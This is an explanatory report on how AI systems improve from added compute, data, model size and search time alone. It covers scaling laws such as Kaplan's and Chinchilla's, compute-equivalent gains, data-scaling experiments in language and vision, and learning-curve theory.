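# How AI systems improve from more computing, data or time alone

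## What it means to improve from added resources alone

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can improve because someone finds a better method, or because its developers give the same method more training data, a bigger model, a longer training run or more time to search for an answer. Most improvements combine the two. Researchers try to measure them separately because added resources have more predictable effects. Anyone with enough money can buy more computing, and its effect tends to follow regular curves, whereas nobody can schedule the discovery of a better method. Knowing how much past progress came from each source therefore helps in predicting how fast AI will improve, and what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

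In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold a year. Over the same years, researchers also changed the design of the networks, the training procedures and the choice of data. Comparing finished systems is therefore not enough, on its own, to tell which of these changes caused the improvement.

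### Moving along a curve and moving the curve

It helps to write performance as a function of two things, the method M and the resources R:

P = f(M, R)

A resource here is any input that developers can increase without changing the method. Plotting performance against the amount of a resource, with the method fixed, gives a curve whose steepness shows the returns to that resource. Adding resources moves a system along its curve, while a new idea changes the method and produces a different curve, which is usually higher and sometimes has a different slope.

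Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, plots capability against training computation. Better software shifts the curve to the left because the same capability then takes less computation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the same shift in a 2025 essay, with dollars on the horizontal axis. In his example, an innovation that doubles the value of computing lets a developer reach 40 percent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 percent for $50 million instead of $100 million.

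Economists have long distinguished added resources from better ideas. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) starts from a production function, Y = A·L^α·K^β·IT^γ, in which output Y depends on labour L, ordinary capital K, computing IT and a multiplier A, which includes the effect of ideas. Economists calculate A as a residual, so it also includes everything else the measured inputs fail to explain, including measurement error. Much the same is true of many estimates of how much ideas have contributed to progress in AI.

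### The resources and how they are connected

Data means the examples from which a system learns. For language models, it is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training compute is the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. After training, a system can also use more search or thinking time. A chess program can examine more positions before it moves, and a language model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Researchers call the arithmetic at this stage test-time compute.

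Training compute is not independent of data and model size. In a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes through, so reading a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much as the reading. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added these up to get

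C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens thus uses about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller costs, chiefly that of relating each token to the earlier ones in the passage, but it is accurate enough that later work such as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) relies on it. It also gives a price for thinking time. Answering a question needs no backward pass, so a model spends about 2N FLOP on each token it writes, and an answer ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much.

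A developer with ten times the compute can use it for more parameters, more training tokens or both, and the choice affects how much the model improves. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss, the model's prediction error, fell predictably when model size and data grew together, but increasing only one soon brought little improvement. In their fits, a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid a penalty in loss.

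### Running time and calendar time

People also say that AI improves "with time". One sense of "time" here is running time, or how long a program runs, which trades off against the speed of the hardware. A million seconds on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives 10²¹ FLOP, and so does a hundred thousand seconds on a machine ten times as fast. A claim that a system got better just by running longer is therefore a claim about compute, and a running time in days is hard to interpret without a description of the machine.

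Calendar time brings several changes at once, as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and people have new ideas. A chart of performance against date therefore combines their effects. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, cites a rise of about 30 percent a year in the FLOP that a dollar buys. At that rate, the same budget buys roughly six times as much computing after seven years, even without new ideas.

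Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute used to train leading language models since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *longest training run* data. But lengthening a run doesn't always increase the compute it delivers by a given date. If a developer has to finish by a fixed date and buys its hardware at the start of the run, starting a month later loses a month of running time but provides a faster machine for the whole run. If the speed that the developer can afford grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length 1/g delivers the most compute by the deadline. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* estimates this length at about 3.55 years if only the hardware improves, and about nine months if budgets also grow.

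### Diminishing returns, and the shapes they take

Adding more of a resource nearly always brings diminishing returns, with each equal addition helping less than the one before. For example, a program that sorts photographs might go from 70 to 80 percent correct with its first thousand extra examples, to 84 percent with the next thousand, and to 86 percent with the thousand after that.

In a logarithmic relation, every tenfold increase in the resource adds the same amount to the result. If 10 units give a score of 40 and 100 give 50, then 1,000 give 60. The second step adds the same ten points as the first but takes ten times as many extra units, 900 rather than 90. Searching ahead in a game roughly follows this pattern, because with ten possible moves at each turn, every further turn of lookahead multiplies the positions to examine by ten.

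Thompson and colleagues found logarithmic relations between computing power and performance in five fields where economic theory would usually assume a power law. Tenfold more computing was associated with a three-day weather forecast that was a third of a degree more accurate, and with 6.7 more points out of 100 on a measure of how well a simulated protein matched the real one. This is why exponentially cheaper chips mattered so much. When performance follows a logarithmic curve, exponential growth in computing produces steady improvement over the years. However, programs also improved over the same decades, so the slopes estimated from the historical record may include some of the gains from better programming. An experiment that gives one fixed program more computing avoids this problem.

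In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss to model size as L = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, so a loss of 4.00 becomes 3.80, then 3.61, then 3.43. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times as large. Their exponent for optimally allocated compute is 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. A formula like this, which predicts performance from resources, is called a scaling law, though "law" is a somewhat strong word for a curve fitted to past runs.

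No such curve can keep falling forever. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend within their range but noted that the loss has to flatten before it reaches zero. No reader can always predict the next word of a text, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, add a constant, L = E + A·C^(−α), and set E at 1.9 for the web text they used. Only the part above E shrinks. If that part starts at 2.0 and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, the total loss goes from 3.9 to 2.9, 2.4 and 2.15, but never falls below 1.9. In terms of performance, this limit is a ceiling, which a method approaches but does not pass, however much of the resource it gets.

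Ceilings on improvement have different causes. The unpredictability of text limits every method. Other ceilings are specific to one method, and a better method may surpass them. Still others come from a shortage of another resource, as Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula for model size and data shows. If the model grows without limit while the data stays at 540 million tokens, the predicted loss levels off at about 3.0. With ten times the data, it levels off at about 2.4. Someone who increased only the model size would see the loss stop falling and might wrongly conclude that the method could not improve further.

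The shape of a curve also depends on the scale of measurement. A percentage cannot exceed 100, so a curve in percentages must flatten even if the system goes on improving at harder tasks. For games, researchers mostly use the Elo rating, which has no top. It converts the difference d between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

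Only the difference between two players' Elo ratings matters, and it determines their expected scores. A player's expected score is 50 percent against an equally rated opponent, about 76 percent with a lead of 200 points and about 91 percent with a lead of 400. If each tenfold increase in search adds the same number of Elo points, as it roughly does in the historical chess record, then Elo rises with the logarithm of search, and each tenfold increase produces a player with the same expected score against its predecessor.

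### Pricing an idea in compute

Once we know how much performance improves with compute, we can measure an idea by the extra compute that would give the same improvement. Suppose an old method scores 40 on a test at 10²² FLOP, a new method scores 50 with the same compute, and both gain 10 points with every tenfold increase. The old method would then need ten times as much compute to match the new one.

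| Training compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 40 | 50 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 50 | 60 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 60 | 70 |

The old method needs 10²³ FLOP to score 50, and the new one needs 10²², a tenth as much. Because the curves are parallel, this factor of ten is the same on every row. Researchers call it the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it for techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as teaching it to use a calculator. They measure the performance of a model with training compute C after the technique is added, then estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C.

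Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods in use. The new method has a gain of 10, so at 10²² FLOP its effective compute is 10²³ in the old method's terms. If a laboratory moves from the old method at 10²² FLOP to the new one at 10²⁴, its score rises from 40 to 70. The hundredfold increase in compute accounts for 20 of the 30 points and the new method for the other 10, while effective compute grows a thousandfold. A single number like this is convenient for economic models, and *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI would affect the economy, uses effective compute as its core input. However, the combined number doesn't show how much of the growth came from added compute and how much from better methods.

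The calculation is this simple only because the curves are parallel. When they are not, the value of an idea depends on the amount of compute, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such an improvement scale-dependent.

Even with parallel curves, it is easy to read too much into a compute-equivalent gain. An idea that adds g points where a tenfold increase in compute adds b points has a gain of 10^(g/b). In the example, the gain is 10. If a tenfold increase in compute had added only 5 points, the same 10-point idea would have had a gain of 100. The same improvement therefore counts as a larger gain where compute helps less. That probably helps to explain the most extreme entry in Davidson and colleagues' survey, a training technique that teaches models to follow instructions. Its gain exceeded 3,900 on instruction-following, but it brought no gain on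 many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, since more compute tends to help with nearly everything.

Measured improvement also depends on how efficiently the baseline model was trained. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If AlexNet's developers had stopped their original run earlier, after 62 passes through the data, the factor would have been 30 with the same later methods. Part of the measured progress therefore came from the length of the original run, which is why Davidson and colleagues require the comparison model to reach its performance with as little compute as possible.

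### What counts as the same method

All of this assumes that we can tell when a method has stayed the same. Under a strict definition, improvement without new insight means running the same code with larger numbers in it. A looser definition also lets developers adjust settings to the new size and fix what breaks, as long as they introduce no new principle. The rest of this report uses the looser definition because hardly any large training run would meet the strict one. An experiment that does meet the strict definition gives cleaner evidence, because there is less room to dispute whether the method changed.

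The strict reading is too narrow for large runs because some settings need retuning as models grow. For example, the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, depends on model size. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, estimated the best one for each, and fitted a formula that they used to set the rate for every model in their scaling experiments. If they had used the same rate at every size instead of the same formula, the larger models would have trained badly and the returns to compute would have looked worse than they are. Following a known rule as the model grows keeps a system on its curve, and under the looser reading it is not a new insight.

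Engineering that makes a bigger run possible is harder to classify. The February 2026 forum post gives the example of a company whose chips do useful arithmetic 60 percent of the time. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40 percent. Clever programming brings it back to 60. The post counts such work as "more compute", which seems right because it avoids double counting. If the company doubled its chips, it now does twice as much useful arithmetic as before, and that factor of two already includes the recovery from 40 to 60 percent. Multiplying it by a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms would count the recovery twice.

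Attributing a gain to added resources alone can hide how much ingenuity it required. Patel and Han argue in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) that research on model design contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, since long runs on many chips are prone to instability and to running out of memory. An old method may have no curve to extend at large scale, because the run would fail before getting there. A forecaster who extends the curve is therefore assuming that researchers will keep finding ways to make larger runs work.

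More text from the same source is naturally counted as an added resource, while better text is a change of method, which Epoch AI counts as software progress. To measure the effect of better text, Patel and Han combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and newer model designs as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The newer collections were also much bigger, but that probably explains little of the gain from data, because a training run of that size needs about 6 billion tokens at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and the 2019 collection already had about 9 billion.

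Careful selection of training data may lose its value in larger runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters, the programs that discard low-quality text, with plentiful compute and scarce data. The unfiltered pool eventually beat every filter tested. In this case more compute made filtering unnecessary, a result the title links to a well-known argument about AI research in general.

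Sources disagree on whether a better choice of which resource to increase counts as an algorithmic advance. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most new compute on model size. For a hundredfold increase in compute, their exponents imply about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. The later Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow equally, by ten times each, which produces a better model with the same code and the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an algorithmic advance, worth a factor of about 3.7 at the training scales of 2023, while the forum post treats it as the correction of a mistaken setting. Which description fits depends on whether performance is plotted against data or compute. The better model is further along the same curve when plotted against data, but on a different curve when plotted against compute. Most estimates use compute, so they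 count the correction as an algorithmic advance.

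## More examples for the same learner: word choice and image recognition

Of all the resources, training data is the easiest to vary on its own. An experimenter can run the same learning program on a thousand examples and then on ten thousand. In 2001, few researchers in language processing did this on a large scale. They mostly compared learning methods on collections of a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were already online. Two Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill, wanted to build a better grammar checker. They could have refined the algorithms or found richer ways to describe a word's surroundings, but they first tried giving an existing program much more text, as they reported in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001).

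### Choosing between confusable words

The program had to choose between words that people mix up, such as "to", "two" and "too", or "then" and "than". The experimenter hides the word, and the program guesses it from the words nearby. Any well-edited text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They tested the programs on a million words from the Wall Street Journal that they had kept out of the training text.

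They trained four learners on growing portions of the collection. Three of them (winnow, the perceptron and naive Bayes) weigh evidence from the words and short phrases around the gap. The fourth is little more than a lookup table. It records which word appeared most often between each pair of left and right neighbours, and uses a single neighbour if the pair wasn't in its training data.

Average accuracy across ten sets of confusable words rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training words, up to a billion. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 percent with a million words to 98.8 percent with a billion, which cut errors by about two-thirds. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, which cut errors almost in half.

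A companion paper, Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, includes an earlier curve for winnow that stops at a million words and seems to be flattening out. The curve's horizontal axis is linear, and a logarithmic curve plotted that way seems to flatten wherever the data end.

The ranking of the learners also changed. The lookup table was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the learner that did worst at a million words improved a great deal. Banko and Brill do not explain the change, but the lookup table probably fell behind because it uses only the two adjacent words, so more text cannot help it use clues further away. The choice of learner also mattered less than the amount of text. The worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million.

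When three of the learners voted, they beat the best single learner on small collections, but they gained little beyond a million words and did worse on the largest collections. Voting helps when one learner is right where another is wrong, and this became rarer with more data. Between a million and a billion words, the share of one learner's mistakes that a second learner got right fell from 26 to 16 percent.

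Banko and Brill also sampled the mistakes winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, an informative word was near the gap but had never appeared in training, so more text could help. In another 42 percent, the nearby words did not determine the answer, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", where "your" fits just as well. The remaining 1 percent were mistakes in the newspaper. If the sample is typical, unlimited text would still leave 43 percent of the errors, so the error rate could fall by a factor of 2.3 at most. The accuracy curves still looked straight at a billion words, so a straight curve is rather weak evidence that accuracy is far from its ceiling.

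The extra text also needed correct labels. In another experiment, Banko and Brill started with a million correctly labelled words, had ten classifiers label the extra text, and added the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent when they drew on 100 million words, but fell to 95.9 percent at 500 million.

### Three hundred million labelled images

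Image recognition was in a similar position sixteen years later. Networks had grown much bigger since 2012, but researchers still trained most of them on about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

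They trained a standard 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full collection, then adapted each version to other tasks, such as finding the objects in a photograph. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, despite the bad labels. On COCO, a test of object detection, a network first trained on the 300 million images scored 36.7 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for one first trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet's own test, prior training on the larger collection raised accuracy modestly, from 77.5 to 79.2 percent, though it had about 250 times as many images as ImageNet.

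Bigger networks gained more from the larger collection, which added 1.87 points on COCO for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. An earlier group had seen object detection performance level off at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspect that that group's networks were too small to benefit from more.

The experiment did not hold compute fixed, however. Each network made four passes through its images, so the run on 300 million took thirty times as many training steps as the run on 10 million. Longer training on the same 300 million images also raised the COCO score, from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. Part of the logarithmic gain therefore probably came from more training compute. But the researchers used settings that suited a million images, and they stopped at four passes instead of the planned ten because four already took two months on 50 graphics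 processors. They think their results understate the value of data.

### Power laws in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured error rather than accuracy. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, they trained networks on portions of a dataset that roughly doubled at each step, and searched for the best model size at each one. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In every field they tried, error fell as a power law in the number of examples n:

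error = a · n^(−β)

The exponent β determines how fast the error falls. Halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

| Task | Measure of error | β | Error left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
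| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 86% | 39,000 times |

These exponents also depend on how one counts errors, so they do not cleanly rank the fields by difficulty. On ImageNet, β was 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted, but 0.488 when it had five guesses. Even so, the gap between images and text is very large, and Kaplan and colleagues later found a similarly small exponent for language model size.

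Better architectures mostly lowered the error curve without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words had exponents within about 1 percent of each other, as did two designs for speech recognition. Changing the training procedure had a similar effect on a model that predicted text one character at a time, cutting its error by about 5 percent at every data size. With an exponent of about 0.094, that cut is worth 1.7 times as much data. In speech recognition, a 5 percent cut would be worth only 1.2 times as much, because error falls faster as data grows.

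This seems to conflict with Banko and Brill's result, in which the curves crossed. The difference probably comes from what each team held fixed. Hestness and colleagues let the model grow with the data. When they fixed its size, the curves flattened. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A learner that reaches its ceiling early can be overtaken by one that started out worse, as the lookup table was. The finding about architectures rests on only a few designs in each field, so another design could still have a steeper curve.

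Hestness and colleagues also read Banko and Brill's curves as power laws, and found it curious that Sun and colleagues had concluded that the gains were logarithmic. The two shapes are hard to tell apart over a short range. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.05, an error of 50 percent falls to 44.6 percent with ten times the data and to 39.7 percent with a hundred times. A little noise would hide the difference between those drops of 5.4 and 4.8 points, and Sun and colleagues' subsets covered only a factor of 30. The choice of formula matters more when extending the curve far beyond the data.

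### Why each example adds less than the one before

Older theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, much larger than those in the table. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) showed how smaller exponents can arise if the rare cases never run out. In Hutter's model, every example is one case from an infinite list, and the learner memorises the answer to each case it meets, so it makes a mistake only when a case is new to it.

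If case i has probability p_i, the chance that n random examples all miss it is (1 − p_i)^n. The expected error is the chance that the next case is i and that the learner has never seen it, added up over all cases:

E(n) = Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n

Suppose the most common case makes up half of all examples, the next a sixth and the next a twelfth, so that the case at rank i has probability 1/(i(i+1)), or roughly 1/i². The cases after rank k then have a combined probability of 1/(k+1). After n examples, the learner has probably seen the cases with a probability well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. The boundary is where 1/k² = 1/n, or k = √n, so the remaining error is about 1/√n.

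After 100 examples, the learner knows roughly the ten most common cases, and the rest have a combined probability of 1/11, or 9 percent. A more careful calculation gives an error of 0.886/√n, or 8.9 percent. After 10,000 examples, the error is 0.89 percent, so a hundred times as many examples cut it by a factor of ten.

In this model, the error is also the chance that the next example contains anything new. That chance is about one in 11 after 100 examples and about one in 113 after 10,000. The other examples repeat what the learner has already seen.

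The same steps work for other frequencies. If p_i falls as i^−(1+α), the boundary lies at rank n^(1/(1+α)), and the cases beyond it have a combined probability that shrinks as n^(−β), with

β = α/(1 + α)

The example above has α = 1 and β = 0.5. If α is 0.1, rare cases make up much more of the total, and β drops to 0.091.

| Examples | Error with α = 1 | Error with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 63% |
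| 1 million | 0.089% | 34% |
| 1 billion | 0.0028% | 18% |

In the right-hand column, a thousand times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 1.9. That is close to the fall for "among" and "between", though Hutter did not fit the model to that task.

Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning, because real networks generalise from the cases they have seen to similar ones. The link between β and the frequencies may not hold outside the model. The shape of the error curve also depends on how many rare cases there are. If there were only m equally common cases, the error would fall exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m), once the learner had seen most of them.

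Other kinds of data produce different curves. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data generated by several layers of hidden rules. A learner that has to infer those rules can have an S-shaped curve, improving little at first until it has enough examples. So while rare cases are a plausible reason for diminishing returns, they are unlikely to explain every learning curve.

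### Choosing examples instead of adding them

If most new examples repeat old ones, careful selection should greatly reduce the number needed. In the model with α = 1, one example of each of the 100 most common cases leaves an error of about 1 percent, while random sampling needs about 8,000 examples to match that. But someone still has to find the selected examples, and the hundredth most common case appears only about once in 10,000 draws. Selection therefore reduces training and labelling more than it reduces collecting. It also helps less when rare cases dominate. With α = 0.1, a perfect choice of a million examples leaves an error of 25 percent, compared with 34 percent for a million random ones.

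Banko and Brill had already tried selecting which examples to label in 2001. They trained ten classifiers on slightly different samples and asked for labels on the cases where they disagreed. Taking only the most disputed cases gave a sample with too many difficult ones, so they chose half of each batch at random. This mix beat purely random sampling for the same number of labels, and it worked better the more unlabelled text they could choose from.

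Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked whether selecting training examples could beat the power law. They analysed a simple classifier that learns a dividing line between two classes, and ranked its training examples from hard (close to the line) to easy (far from it). Keeping the hard examples works best when data is plentiful, because they fix the line's exact position. When data is scarce, keeping the easy ones works better, because the classifier has not yet learned the basics.

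If the fraction of examples kept is fixed, the error falls quickly at first but then returns to the same power law as with random data. To beat that power law, the fraction has to shrink as the pool grows. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept if the ranking is perfect, but eventually returns to a power law if it is not. For instance, if the line used for the ranking is 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24 percent of the pool does not help in the long run.

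Sorscher and colleagues then trained image networks on selected parts of three collections, including ImageNet, and the error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. In practice, they could drop only about 20 percent of ImageNet without losing accuracy, and most of the published ways to rank examples worked poorly on it. They also measured error against the number of examples kept, so their results give little indication of how many someone must first collect. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues, more pessimistically, that methods which score each example separately generally fail when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, the range where they would have to work to beat the power law.

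Choosing better images counts as a change of method, just as choosing better text does for language models. So when a new dataset is both bigger and better chosen, only part of the improvement comes from the added data.

### Image recognition with billions of images

Image collections have since grown far beyond 300 million. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models to match images with text from the web, using 1, 10 or 100 billion different pairs. They showed every model 100 billion pairs in total, repeating pairs from the smaller collections. This kept compute fixed, unlike Sun and colleagues' experiment. The table gives the largest model's error rates on ImageNet and on Dollar Street, where the task was to identify which part of the world a photograph of a household came from.

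| Different training pairs | Error on ImageNet | Error on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| 10 billion | 25.6% | 59.1% |
| 100 billion | 24.9% | 53.7% |

On ImageNet, the first tenfold increase reduced error by 4.0 points and the second by only 0.7. On Dollar Street, the two increases reduced error by 5.5 and 5.4 points. The second increase also helped with rarer languages such as Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04 percent of the collection. This fits the rare-cases explanation, since 10 billion pairs probably cover most of what ImageNet tests, while performance on unusual objects and languages still improves with more. Someone who looked only at ImageNet might conclude that more data had stopped helping.

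In the same study, selecting examples had the opposite effect. Filtering the data to 5 billion pairs with well-matched English text improved results on standard Western tests but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. The best way to choose examples therefore depends on what the model has to do.

Models that learn from images without labels or captions have also kept improving with size. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), such models became more useful for answering questions about pictures as they grew to 7 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained another model of that size in *DINOv3* (2025). Its training set contained 1.689 billion selected images, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound images. But size and data were not enough, because long training made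 models with more than about 300 million parameters worse at describing individual parts of an image, and the team needed a new technique to stop this.

A larger image collection can even make a network less accurate when the training budget is fixed. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on satellite images, showing it 200 million images in total each time. With the full collection of 51 million different images, it averaged 89.1 percent on six classification tests. With a random 1.5 percent of the collection, repeated many times, it averaged 92.2 percent. The smaller set's lead shrank to 0.8 points when the network was tested another way.

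ImageNet gave the opposite result at larger training budgets. Removing about half of its images lowered the score by 4.65 points when the network processed 100 million images in total, counting repeats. At 20 million, the half-size collection did slightly better. Satellite collections contain many pictures of the same places in different seasons and weather, which may explain why most of the extra images added little, but not why they made the network worse. Barseghyan and colleagues suspect that some combinations of images interfere with learning, but they have not established this.

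## Bigger language models trained on more text

The image experiments mostly varied the data, but language models allow a fuller test. They learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so the text needs no labels, as with Banko and Brill's confusable words, and developers can increase model size, data and compute enormously. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how much increasing each of the three improved the models' predictions.

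The researchers measured loss on text kept out of training. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They reported the average over many tokens. A loss of 3.0 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 5 percent, and a loss of 2.0 means 13.5 percent.

### From Kaplan's curves to GPT-3

Kaplan's models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To measure the effect of each resource, the team kept the others from running short. They trained models of different sizes on the full collection, trained large models on limited amounts of text, and looked for the best model size at each compute budget. In each case loss followed a power law, falling by 16 percent with a tenfold increase in model size, 20 percent with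 ten times the data and 11 percent with ten times the compute. Compute had the smallest effect because the budget has to cover both a larger model and more training.

The network's shape had little effect on the loss. A very wide 6-layer model had a loss within 3 percent of that of a narrower 48-layer model with about as many parameters, so developers could enlarge a model without finding a new design each time. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the team recommended training very large models and stopping long before the loss leveled off.

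OpenAI soon tried this on a much larger scale with GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2, and a similar design. The main design change was that some layers used less computation to relate each token to earlier ones. The training text also grew, from 40 to 570 gigabytes according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), and came from more sources. A comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 therefore mixes the effects of size and data.

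Brown and colleagues also trained eight versions of their model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Apart from size, they changed only routine settings such as the learning rate. Loss stayed close to Kaplan's power law over another hundredfold increase in compute.

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). GPT-2 had correctly answered 4 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 answered 14.6 percent from an instruction alone and 29.9 percent after seeing examples. It also added three-digit numbers correctly 80 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of these addition problems and found only 17, so it had not simply memorised the answers.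 People correctly distinguished its short news articles from human ones 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 76 percent for the smallest version. But GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading and logical inference, and it could almost never read a word spelled backwards.

### The Chinchilla formula

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and other developers followed the same approach. By early 2022, the largest models had 137 to 530 billion parameters, but none had been trained on much more than 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked whether this was a good use of compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

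They estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. For one estimate, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and picked the best model at each budget. For another, they fixed nine budgets and varied the model size, which gave U-shaped curves of loss. At a given budget, a model that is too small cannot represent enough of the patterns in the text, and one that is too large sees too little text. Both methods led to the conclusion that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The remaining method was to fit a formula to all the results:

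L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The model's total loss is the sum of E and these two terms, so enlarging the model does not reduce B/D^β.

The formula's first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a chart from the original paper and refitted the formula.

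| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used. The two sets of constants differ widely, but for a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens they give losses of 2.16 and 2.17, because the lower E in the original fit nearly cancels its larger data term. So a formula can fit the measured range fairly well and still give a poor estimate of the lowest loss that scaling can reach.

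### What ten times the compute buys

To find the best split for a budget C, we minimise the loss subject to C = 6ND. At the best point, moving a little compute from data to model size lowers one term exactly as much as it raises the other:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

With the corrected constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best amount of data as C^0.49. The table starts from a budget of 10²² FLOP and multiplies it by ten in two different ways.

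| Budget and split | Parameters | Tokens | Model term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, best split | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.166 | 0.158 | 2.141 |
| 10²³ FLOP, best split | 29 billion | 566 billion | 0.110 | 0.105 | 2.032 |
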